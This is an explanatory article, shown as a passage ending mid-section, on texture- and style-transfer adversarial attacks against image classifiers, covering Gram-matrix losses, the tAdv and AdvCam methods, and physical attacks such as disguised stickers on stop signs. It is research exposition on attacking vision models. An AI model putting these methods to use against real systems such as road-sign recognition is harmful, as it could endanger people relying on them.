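# Texture transfer and style-transfer adversarial attacks on image classifiers

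## What is texture transfer, and how does it become an attack?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "backpack". An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier picks a wrong class while people still see the original content. Texture-transfer and style-transfer attacks create adversarial examples by copying the texture or style of one picture (the reference image) onto a photograph (the victim image). The attacker chooses a reference image and runs an optimisation that brings the victim image's visual statistics closer to those of the reference image until the classifier errs.

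Texture-transfer attacks combine two lines of computer vision research. The first began in 2013 with the discovery that tiny changes in pixel values can change a neural network's classification. The second is neural style transfer, a 2015 technique that renders a photograph in the style of a chosen painting. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong et al., 2019) introduced one such attack, tAdv, which adds texture from a photograph of another class. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma et al., 2020) introduced another, AdvCam, which disguises the alteration as something ordinary, such as a stain.

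### The limit on pixel change

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel staying in its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$, in which the first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the classifier towards the label $l$. With AlexNet, an early deep network for object recognition, they turned photographs of assorted things into "ostriches". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

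Later papers mostly turned the problem round. They fix a budget $\epsilon$ and search inside it for the change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss on the true label $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

The size measure is called an $L_p$ norm, and the subscript determines how the pixel changes are combined. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_1$ sums the absolute changes, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty defence papers that follow this rule. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as the result of a small perturbation to a natural image.

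Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice but which is a large change in every $L_p$ norm. In the extreme case of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that erasing a few important edges can alter what people perceive while changing the image only slightly in $L_p$ norm. Closeness in $L_p$ is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts it. For the same reason, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of adversarial images in *Perceptual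 Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) to test fifteen other fidelity measures as replacements. A sufficiently small norm still guarantees that nobody will see the change, but a norm limit cannot cover all the changes that an attacker could get away with.

Gilmer and colleagues' second objection was about motive. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need a completely undetectable change. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get past an automated copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a border round the picture. Gilmer and colleagues proposed looser rules for research, including "content-preserving" changes, where the subject must stay recognisable, and "non-suspicious" inputs, which need only look real. Texture and style attacks fit those rules well. But the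 same paper also gives an argument against them, since a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag.

Both groups also had more practical reasons for their attacks. Bhattad and colleagues cite evidence that defences trained on norm-bounded changes fail against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Duan and colleagues faced the difficulty that a camera does not pick up very small changes on a physical object.

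### Feature maps and the Gram matrix

An attack without a pixel budget needs another way to keep the altered picture plausible. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) defines texture transfer as synthesising a texture from a source image while preserving the semantic content (the objects and the scene) of a target image. Earlier algorithms resampled pixels from the source and used low-level cues such as brightness to preserve the target's structure. Gatys and colleagues instead measured both texture and content inside a convolutional neural network already trained to recognise objects.

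Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel. A layer $l$ with $N_l$ filters and $M_l$ positions yields a matrix $F^l$, in which $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Filters in the early layers cover a few pixels, while filters in deeper layers cover larger regions and respond to more complex structure. The usual choice is VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers interspersed with 5 pooling layers that shrink the feature maps. Its weights stay fixed throughout. A network used this way is called a feature extractor, and it need not be the classifier under attack.

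Gravel is gravel wherever it lies in the frame, so a description of texture ought to ignore position. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, got rid of position by multiplying each pair of channels together and summing over the whole image:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}.$$

The resulting $N_l \times N_l$ table is the Gram matrix. Entry $(i, j)$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same places.

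For example, a layer with two channels and four positions might have $f_1=(1,0,1,0)$ and $f_2=(1,1,0,0)$. Each channel is active twice, so $G_{11}=G_{22}=2$, and they are active together only at the first position, so $G_{12}=1$. Sliding both channels one position to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives $(0,1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. Each is still active twice, and they are active together only at the second position, so $G$ is unchanged. The same shift would also leave $G$ unchanged for a reference image with different channels.

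| Image | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12}$ | $G_{22}$ | Squared Gram distance from the original | Squared position-by-position distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1,0,1,0) | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | (0,1,0,1) | (0,1,1,0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Reference | (1,1,1,0) | (0,0,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A Gram matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur, so the shift leaves it unchanged even though six of the eight feature values change. The reference differs from the original in only one Gram entry, $G_{11}$, although its channels are active in quite different places.

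A real network loses less information about position than the toy example does. Each filter covers a patch of the image, so the arrangement inside that patch is preserved, and the patches grow with depth. When Gatys and colleagues synthesised a "texture" from an ordinary photograph, the result kept the local structure but lost the global layout. They also noticed that a yellow box in the corner of one source image repeatedly appeared near the same corner of the synthetic images. Some feature maps are active only along the image border, probably because VGG-19 pads its inputs with zeros, so the statistics retain some information about position.

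To test the description, they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a source texture. Matching only the lowest layer produced something close to structureless noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced natural textures almost indistinguishable from the source, though very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. The synthesis failed completely when random weights replaced the trained ones, so the learned filters matter as much as the formula. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses this procedure, changing only how the layers are weighted.

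### Style, content and smoothness losses

Style transfer turns these measurements into quantities to minimise. Write $x'$ for the image under construction, $G^l$ for its Gram matrix in layer $l$, and $A^l$ for that of the reference image. The style loss is

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l w_l \, \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2} \sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $w_l$ is the weight of each layer. Papers on tAdv and its relatives call the same kind of quantity a texture loss. The fraction in front is a matter of convention, and the convention varies. In the toy example, where the squared Gram distance is 1, it gives a loss of 1/256. A later paper on the method, *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016), divides the Gram matrix itself by the number of positions, which would make the squared distance 1/16 before any further weighting. A "style weight" of 100 in one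 program can therefore mean something quite different in another.

The content loss compares features position by position. With $P^l$ for the victim image's features and $F^l$ for those of $x'$,

$$L_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F^l_{ik}-P^l_{ik}\right)^2.$$

The shifted image in the table has a content loss of 3, half of the 6 in the last column, and a style loss of zero. The result of style transfer also depends on which layer is used to match content. Features from early layers determine nearly every pixel, and Gatys and colleagues found that matching content there made the painting's texture look as if it had merely been laid over the photograph. Features from a deeper layer, such as the conv4_2 layer they used, preserve the objects and their arrangement but let edges and colours change, so style and scene merge.

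Style transfer then minimises $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$. In general no image satisfies both terms perfectly, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sets the balance between them. At $10^{-4}$ Gatys and colleagues obtained a texturised version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left; at $10^{-1}$ the photograph was clearly visible and the style was weak. They also transferred the style of a photograph of New York by night onto one of London by day. They conceded that the result was not fully photorealistic and had low-level noise, which is easier to overlook in an imitation painting. This is a serious weakness for an attacker who wants the output to pass as a photograph.

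A smoothness loss addresses noise of this kind. It does not come from Gatys and colleagues, who used no such term, but from work on reconstructing images out of their network features. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity known as total variation:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j}\left((x'_{i,j+1}-x'_{i,j})^2+(x'_{i+1,j}-x'_{i,j})^2\right)^{b/2}.$$

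Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and the exponent $b$ controls how the penalty treats edges. If pixel values along a row climb from 0 to 1, the total penalty with $b=1$ is 1, whether the climb happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With $b=2$, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the ten steps total only 0.1, so minimising the penalty favours blurs over sharp edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $b=1$ left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, while $b=2$ removed the spikes but washed the picture out. AdvCam uses $b=1$.

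### A simpler description of style

A Gram matrix for a layer of 512 channels has over 130,000 distinct entries. Much less will often do. Already in the texture experiments, matching only the average activation of each channel (1,024 numbers across five layers) produced what Gatys and colleagues called interesting textures. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, described style by two numbers per channel, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions. Their operation, AdaIN for short, takes the features $u$ of a content image and the features $v$ of a style image and computes, channel by channel,

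$$\text{AdaIN}(u,v)=\sigma(v)\,\frac{u-\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}+\mu(v).$$

In the toy example, $f_1=(1,0,1,0)$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while the reference channel $(1,1,1,0)$ has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43. AdaIN turns the first into roughly $(1.18, 0.32, 1.18, 0.32)$. The channel is now more active overall, but its peaks are in the same positions.

These two numbers determine the diagonal of the Gram matrix, because $G_{ii}/M$ equals $\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2$. They don't determine the off-diagonal entries, which compare pairs of features. For example, replacing $f_2=(1,1,0,0)$ with $(0,1,0,1)$ keeps its mean and standard deviation the same but lowers $G_{12}$ from 1 to 0. Huang and Belongie nevertheless report that a Gram loss gave similar results in their system. Instead of optimising pixels for each new picture, they trained a decoder network to turn the adjusted features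 back into an image, which ran nearly a thousand times faster than the original procedure.

### Adding the classifier

To make an attack out of style transfer, one adds a term for the classifier's error. The general objective, in the form that Duan and colleagues give it, is

$$L = L_{\text{style}}+L_{\text{content}}+L_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

This objective has the same form as the 2013 weighted sum, with the three image losses replacing the pixel norm. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the goal. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, and the loss can be $\log p_y(x')$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Minimising this loss lowers that probability. A targeted attack aims for a chosen class $t$, and AdvCam then uses $-\log p_t(x')+\log p_y(x')$, which falls as the probability of the chosen class rises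 and that of the true class drops. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adversarial loss relative to the other terms. Not every attack uses all four terms; tAdv, for example, has no content loss.

The optimisation changes only pixels, never the networks:

1. Pass the reference image through the feature extractor and store its Gram matrices; pass the victim image through and store its deep features.
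2. Take a starting image, commonly a copy of the victim.
3. Run the current image through both the feature extractor and the classifier, and compute the losses.
4. Work backwards through both networks to find how each pixel affects the total, then move the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers it, within the valid range. If the attack may touch only one region, restore everything outside it.
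5. Repeat until the classifier gives the wanted wrong answer or the steps run out.

The style term in this sum measures distance from the reference image and does not limit distance from the original photograph. Any remaining resemblance to the original comes from the content loss, the starting point and early stopping.

Bhattad and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues (2018) as finding that deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely on texture to classify images. Changing an object's texture might therefore mislead the network while people, who go by shape, still recognise the object.

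An older result from Gatys and colleagues suggests the same thing. They trained a linear classifier only on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The true class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. So statistics without positions hold nearly all the information needed to name the object. This doesn't prove that VGG-19 itself relies on those statistics. Features at that depth also span such large regions that "texture" there includes whole parts of objects.

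### Access and success

How much an attack demonstrates depends on what the attacker knew about the target model, the classifier to be fooled. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute step 4 exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. In AdvCam's tests, for instance, the attacker's network and the target were both VGG-19s, trained separately on ImageNet. An attacker without the target's gradients can make the example on another network, the surrogate model, and hope that it also fools the target. This is transfer between models, which is unrelated to texture transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured it on small networks that classify handwritten digits, where examples made for one network raised another's error rate to between 2%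 and 87%, depending on the pair.

Attacks are usually scored by their success rate, the share of altered images that reach the attack's goal. Targeted attacks aim for a chosen class, while untargeted attacks aim for any error, so their rates measure different things. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so under equal conditions the untargeted rate should never be lower. Gilmer and colleagues treat a lower untargeted rate as a sign that somebody ran the untargeted attack badly. Untargeted rates also need a correction for images the classifier got wrong before they were altered. If a classifier is right on 75% of unaltered photographs and the count includes all of them, an attack that does nothing scores 25%.

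Style attacks need a control that small-perturbation attacks don't, because changing a photograph's texture may cause misclassification even with $\lambda$ set to zero. The error rate under style transfer alone is the stylisation baseline, and only errors above it are evidence that the adversarial loss had any effect.

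## How does tAdv put another class's texture onto a photograph?

tAdv keeps two of the four terms in the general objective, the texture loss and the adversarial loss. Bhattad and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, together with a second attack that changes an image's colours. tAdv is a targeted attack.

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a photograph of a backpack "umbrella" might use a photograph of an umbrella as the reference image. The optimiser changes the pixels of the backpack photograph for only a small, fixed number of steps.

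Write $x$ for the victim image, $x'$ for the altered image, $s$ for the reference image and $t$ for the target class. The objective is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{x'}\;\alpha\,L_{\text{texture}}(x',s)+\beta\,L_{\text{adv}}(x',t).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms, and Bhattad and colleagues vary them in an ablation. The adversarial loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_t(x')$, where $p_t$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Unlike AdvCam's loss, it doesn't need a separate term for the true class, because the probabilities add up to 1 and raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes.

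tAdv computes its texture loss with VGG-19, whichever classifier it attacks. The adversarial loss needs gradients from the target classifier, so the basic attack is white-box.

### Comparing channels from different layers

tAdv reads texture from five layers of VGG-19, known as R11, R21, R31, R41 and R51. Each is the output of the first convolution in one of the network's five blocks, with negative responses set to zero. The layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. For a photograph 224 pixels square, the feature maps shrink from 224 × 224 positions at R11 to 14 × 14 at R51, halving in width and height from each layer to the next.

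The Gram matrices in Gatys and colleagues' method compare channels within a single layer. tAdv uses cross-layer Gram matrices, which compare the channels of one layer with those of another. The idea goes back to Novak and Nikulin (2016), in *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. The version that tAdv adopts comes from Yeh, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics*, a group that includes two of tAdv's own authors, Bhattad and Forsyth. Since the deeper layer $m$ has fewer positions than the shallower layer $l$, its feature maps first have to be enlarged to the same size, an operation written $\uparrow$:

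$$G^{l,m}_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}\,\left(\uparrow F^m\right)_{jk}.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ is large when channel $i$ of the shallower layer and channel $j$ of the deeper layer are strongly active in the same places.

The difference matters for textures in which small elements form larger patterns. Suppose a shallow layer has one channel that responds to white dots and has four positions. A deeper layer has one channel that responds to long curves and has two positions. The curve channel is $(1,0)$ in both images below, and copying each value once enlarges it to $(1,1,0,0)$.

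| Image | Dot channel | Curve channel, enlarged | Dot–dot entry | Curve–curve entry (original size) | Dot–curve entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots on the curve | (1,1,0,0) | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dots off the curve | (0,0,1,1) | (1,1,0,0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The within-layer entries are the same for both images, so a within-layer loss between them is zero, but the cross-layer entry falls from 2 to 0. In a real network the contrast is weaker, because VGG-19 computes its deep channels from its shallow ones, and a deep channel may respond specifically to dotted curves.

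Yeh and Tang (2018) illustrate this effect in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations*. One of their style images consists of strings with a dot at each end. The cross-layer loss reproduced that arrangement, while the within-layer loss did not do so reliably. They also found that the cross-layer loss removed the need to weight individual layers carefully, so an attacker has fewer settings to adjust.

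There is less agreement about which layers to pair. Yeh and colleagues pair each layer with its neighbour, giving four matrices for the five layers. Novak and Nikulin got consistent improvements from pairing neighbouring layers and poor results from pairing distant ones. Yeh and Tang, however, thought the results looked somewhat better with all ten possible pairs than with only neighbours. Both groups judged these results by eye.

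Yeh and Tang also argue that cross-layer matrices achieve more with fewer constraints. The four matrices contain

$$64\times128+128\times256+256\times512+512\times512=434{,}176$$

entries, against 610,304 for the five within-layer matrices. But a within-layer matrix is symmetric, since the entry for channels 3 and 7 equals the entry for channels 7 and 3. Without these duplicates, the five within-layer matrices hold only 305,888 distinct numbers. The cross-layer matrices have no such symmetry, so they actually impose more constraints, and this could be part of the reason they reproduce textures more closely.

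Matching the texture more closely may preserve less of the object. Yeh and colleagues scored style-transfer methods on two measures. "Effectiveness" is how closely the feature statistics of the result match those of the style image. "Coherence" is how well a contour detector, run on the result, recovers the object outlines people drew on the original photograph. They calibrated both measures against people's choices between pairs of images, with 7,032 choices about style and 1,350 about content. A modified cross-layer method was slightly more effective than the best version of Gatys and colleagues' method, but much less coherent.

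This is a drawback for an attacker, because outlines help people recognise the backpack. But Yeh and colleagues measured complete style transfers, and tAdv stops long before the transfer is complete.

### The texture loss

tAdv's texture loss adds up the squared differences between the cross-layer Gram matrices of the altered image and those of the reference image. Up to constant factors, it is

$$L_{\text{texture}}(x',s)=\sum_{(l,m)}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\left(G^{l,m}_{ij}(x')-G^{l,m}_{ij}(s)\right)^2}{\text{std}\left(G^{l,m}(x)\right)},$$

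where the outer sum runs over the pairs of layers. The divisor is the standard deviation of the entries in the victim image's Gram matrix for that pair. Yeh and colleagues' cross-layer loss has no such divisor and uses a weight for each pair instead.

In the printed formula, dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of layer pairs with large Gram entries, but those pairs still have the most influence over the pixels. Suppose the entries for one pair have a standard deviation of 100 and differ from the reference by about 100, while the entries for another pair have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by about 1. Relative to their spread, the two pairs are equally far from the reference. Without the divisor, an entry from the first pair contributes about 10,000 to the loss and an entry from the second about 1. With it, the contributions are about 100 and 1. Dividing by the variance,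 the square of the standard deviation, would have made them equal.

### Starting from the victim image and stopping early

The victim image, the backpack photograph, enters this objective only through the divisor, so nothing in the objective rewards resemblance to it. If the reference image is a photograph of an umbrella, copying it pixel for pixel would bring the texture loss to exactly zero, and the adversarial loss would be close to zero as long as the classifier recognises the umbrella. The best possible solution is, in effect, to replace the backpack photograph with the umbrella photograph.

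Yeh and Tang synthesised textures by running an optimiser for longer on a cross-layer loss, without a content loss. They started from a plain image in the average colour of the texture source and produced a new image of the same texture. tAdv uses much the same loss but starts from a different image and adds a classifier.

The backpack stays visible because the search starts at the victim image and ends after 14 or 42 small steps (one or three rounds of 14). The optimiser is L-BFGS, which Gatys and colleagues also used for style transfer. Plain gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at the current point. L-BFGS also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which gives it a better direction and step length without storing a huge table of second derivatives. It can make substantial progress in a few steps, so the steps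 have to be small to preserve the photograph's content.

Style transfer ordinarily takes much longer than tAdv. Novak and Nikulin describe runs of several hundred iterations, and found that a run sometimes stayed stuck near its starting point for hundreds of them. tAdv can stop before the transfer is complete, because it only has to change the image enough for the classifier to output the target class, and the adversarial loss pushes the pixels towards that result from the first step.

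Early stopping is simple, and it avoids the need to choose a layer and a weight for a content loss. But it gives the attacker less control, because a step count, unlike a content loss, doesn't measure how far the photograph has drifted from the original. The same 14 steps may barely affect one photograph and visibly roughen another.

The change can also be uneven within a single photograph. When Novak and Nikulin started the original style-transfer method from the content image, as tAdv does, it often repainted some regions heavily and hardly changed others. They reduced the problem by subtracting a constant from the features before computing the Gram matrices. tAdv's formula does not include this step, although its different loss and short run may make the problem better or worse.

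A low texture loss does not guarantee a good-looking result. Yeh and colleagues discuss earlier evidence that Gatys and colleagues' method can transfer the same style onto the same photograph well or poorly at nearly the same loss. They attribute this instability to transformations that change the image but not the loss, and they derive such transformations for the cross-layer loss too. An attacker therefore has to look at the picture or measure its appearance in some other way.

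### Choosing the reference image

Bhattad and colleagues compare three ways of picking the reference image: any random image, a random image of the target class, or the target-class image nearest to the victim image. In the backpack example, the last option means using the umbrella photograph most like the backpack photograph.

| Reference image | Targeted success on ResNet-50 | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
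|---|---|---|
| Random image | 99.67% | 3.3 |
| Random image of the target class | 99.72% | 2.8 |
| Nearest image of the target class | 97.99% | 20.1 |

Using the nearest neighbour as the reference image gives the most natural-looking results, and Bhattad and colleagues use it in their main white-box comparison. The form of the loss suggests why, since its gradient with respect to each Gram entry is proportional to the gap between the altered image and the reference. If the two have similar colours and surfaces, the gaps are small and the optimiser has less foreign texture to add. A random reference might be a page of print or a heap of fruit, whose patterns would stand out on a canvas backpack.

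Using the nearest neighbour as the reference lowers the success rate by less than two percentage points, but it fails six or seven times as often as the other options. The extra failures matter little when the attacker has the model's gradients, because an attacker who needs one particular photograph to work can try another reference if the first fails.

The other two rows of the table show that texture from a random image leads to the chosen class about as often as texture taken from that class. The rates differ by 0.05 percentage points, or one image in 2,000. A random image has no systematic connection with the target class, so only the adversarial loss contains information about which class the attacker wants. That loss, rather than the texture of umbrellas, must therefore be what makes the classifier label an image "umbrella".

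This weakens the explanation that tAdv works because ImageNet classifiers rely on texture and so would classify a backpack with an umbrella's texture as an umbrella. The classifiers may well rely on texture, but tAdv's success rate is not evidence that they do. The added texture could still help in a less specific way, by weakening the features of the true class or by making larger pixel changes acceptable to a viewer.

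The reference image also has a large effect on appearance in ordinary style transfer. Yeh and colleagues found that the choice of style image explained most of the variation in their two scores, while the style weight had relatively little effect. They warn that researchers who select style images by hand can mislead themselves about how good a method is. The nearest-neighbour rule picks the reference automatically, so researchers can't choose a flattering one for each photograph.

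### White-box results

The test images came from ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bhattad and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, three convolutional networks introduced between 2014 and 2016. With the nearest neighbour as the reference, tAdv made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class in 97.99% of cases, and its targeted success rates on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 were similarly high. The feature extractor has the same architecture as VGG-19, but the high rates on the other two networks show that the attack doesn't depend on this overlap.

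For ResNet-50, the paper reports 97.99% in its white-box comparison and its comparison of reference images, but 99.00% for the same setting in two other tables. The attack nearly always works at either rate, so the broad conclusions don't change. However, the discrepancy makes it unclear how much more often the attack fails with the nearest neighbour than with a random reference. It would fail about six times as often at 97.99%, but about three times as often at 99.00%.

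Success rates this high are common for white-box attacks on undefended networks. An attacker with exact gradients and no limit on pixel change should seldom fail, and attacks that do limit the change can also come close to 100%. The result shows that tAdv can reach a chosen class despite the constraints of its texture loss and short run. How tAdv ranks against other attacks depends more on how its images look, which Bhattad and colleagues examined in a user study, and on how well it works against other models and after image preprocessing.

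Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, found that tAdv had higher white-box success than NCF and SAE, two attacks that alter only an image's colours. The attacks in this comparison only had to cause any wrong answer, which is easier than producing a chosen class, as tAdv's original tests required. tAdv did better possibly because a texture attack can adjust fine detail all over the image, while a colour attack has to leave the pattern of light and dark largely alone.

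### What the changes look like

Subtracting the victim image from the altered image gives the perturbation, which is the change tAdv makes to each pixel. By the usual pixel measures, this perturbation is much larger than those from attacks that keep the norm small. It is also high-frequency, meaning that it alternates over short distances instead of shifting the brightness or colour of a whole region.

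tAdv's perturbations are high-frequency, like random noise, but when magnified they show repeated marks and strokes. This structure comes from the loss, which is lower when small features occur together with larger ones in the same combinations as in the reference image. Independent changes to individual pixels would not produce those combinations.

Such a pattern is easiest to hide where the photograph already has fine detail, such as fur, gravel or woven cloth, because a viewer may take the extra marks for part of the surface. The marks are easier to see on a clear sky or a smooth wall, and tAdv's objective has no term that steers the changes away from such areas. A reference image with smooth areas of its own reduces the problem but can't solve it, because Gram matrices don't record where in the image a texture appears.

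### From class labels to captions

Bhattad and colleagues also applied their colour and texture attacks to image captioning, using MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with written descriptions. A captioning model produces a sentence one word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next word. Only the adversarial loss has to change for this task, because the texture loss doesn't involve the model under attack.

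For a target caption with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the standard cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p\left(w_k \mid x',w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}\right).$$

Each term measures how likely the model is to produce the next word of the attacker's sentence, given the image and the preceding words. With a one-word caption, the formula reduces to the loss for a single class. Bhattad and colleagues report that the attacks also work on captioning models, which don't choose from a fixed list of classes. Success is harder to score than with a classifier, because a caption can name the attacker's object and still describe the rest of the scene correctly.

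## How does AdvCam disguise an attack as a stain, snow or a logo?

tAdv alters an image file, and the classifier receives that same file. A physical attack is harder, because printing, lighting, viewing angle and the camera's sensor all change the pixels before the classifier receives them. Duan and colleagues designed AdvCam for both situations. The attacker marks out part of a photograph, such as the face of a stop sign, and picks a reference image of something that could plausibly appear there, such as a stain or snow. AdvCam fills the marked region with a pattern that resembles the reference image and makes the classifier err.

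### Why attacks on cameras are easy to see

A camera may miss small changes to an object, while people notice large ones. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that printers reproduce colours imperfectly and that a camera in a moving car sees a road sign from changing distances and angles. They attacked a stop sign with large black and white stickers that resembled graffiti, which people expect on signs and tend to ignore. A road-sign classifier they had built misclassified the sign as the class they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

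In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues did not try to hide their main attack, a printable sticker. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in any scene. When they put it on a table next to a banana, the classifier VGG16's output changed from "banana" (97% confidence) to "toaster" (99%). They argued that many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, and that people who do notice the sticker may take it for art.

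Duan and colleagues object that the stickers look artificial and the patch obtrusive. But Brown and colleagues had also tried a disguise before AdvCam, making patches that resembled a tie-dye pattern and kept much of their effectiveness. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a similar method that keeps the pattern close to a natural image, so that it passes for a painting on a wall.

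Those disguises compare the pattern with a chosen picture pixel by pixel, whereas AdvCam compares Gram matrices, which largely ignore position. The optimiser can therefore put a stain's blotches wherever they most mislead the classifier, as long as the colours and texture are right. A stain has no correct layout for a viewer to compare it with, but a logo does, and a style loss alone could scramble the logo.

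### Filling a region with a chosen style

The attacker's region is a mask $M$, a grid the size of the photograph with a 1 at each pixel that the attack may change and a 0 everywhere else. After each optimisation step, AdvCam restores the pixels outside the region:

$$x' \leftarrow M\odot x' + (1-M)\odot x.$$

Here $x$ is the victim image, $x'$ is the altered image, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. Eykholt and colleagues had already used a mask to confine and shape their stickers. They found that the mask's position affected the result, so they first attacked the whole sign to locate its most vulnerable areas. Duan and colleagues report that AdvCam can succeed with high confidence whether the region is at the centre of the object or off-centre, although a larger region makes success more likely.

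The style loss makes the pattern inside the region more like the reference image. The printed formula for this loss has no mask, so it compares the whole altered photograph with the reference. If the formula were applied literally to a region covering a tenth of the photograph, nine tenths of the positions in each Gram matrix would belong to pixels that can't change, and the optimiser would have to exaggerate the pattern in the remaining tenth to compensate. An implementation can avoid this by summing over the region only.

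The content loss is optional when the region is small and has no distinct content, such as a blank part of a wall. If the region covers the lettering on a sign, the style loss alone could replace the letters with stains, and the content loss counteracts this. In Duan and colleagues' examples, adding the content loss helped preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp.

The smoothness loss penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It does little to improve appearance when both the object and the reference image are smooth. Duan and colleagues still recommend it for physical attacks, citing earlier work in which it made printed attacks more robust. Fine pixel-level detail is also the most likely to be lost in printing or in a slightly blurred photograph.

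tAdv's preferred reference image comes from the target class and resembles the victim image. An AdvCam attacker chooses the reference for its plausibility in the scene. As with tAdv's random references, the target class then has to come from the adversarial loss, since a picture of stains contains nothing specific to barbershops.

The attacker must choose both the region and the reference by hand. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this, though they left the graffiti stickers out of their experiments because each one needs manual design. They suggest that software that divides a picture into objects could automate AdvCam's manual choices. A later attack, *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), uses learned patterns of natural damage.

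### The adversarial loss

AdvCam minimises $\log p_y$ in an untargeted attack and $-\log p_t+\log p_y$ in a targeted one, where $y$ is the true class and $t$ the target. These formulas come from a revised version of the paper that Duan and colleagues released in June 2020. The conference version gives $-\log p_y$ for untargeted attacks and $\log p_t$ for targeted ones. Minimising those would make the true class more likely and the target class less likely, so anyone implementing AdvCam from that version needs to change the signs.

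AdvCam's targeted loss differs from tAdv's, which is $-\log p_t$ alone. A classifier computes a raw score $z$ for each class and converts it into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. This divisor is the same for $p_t$ and $p_y$, so it cancels in AdvCam's loss. The result is $z_y-z_t$, which depends only on the scores of the true class and the target class. The table below uses invented probabilities for a street sign that the attacker wants the classifier to call a barbershop.

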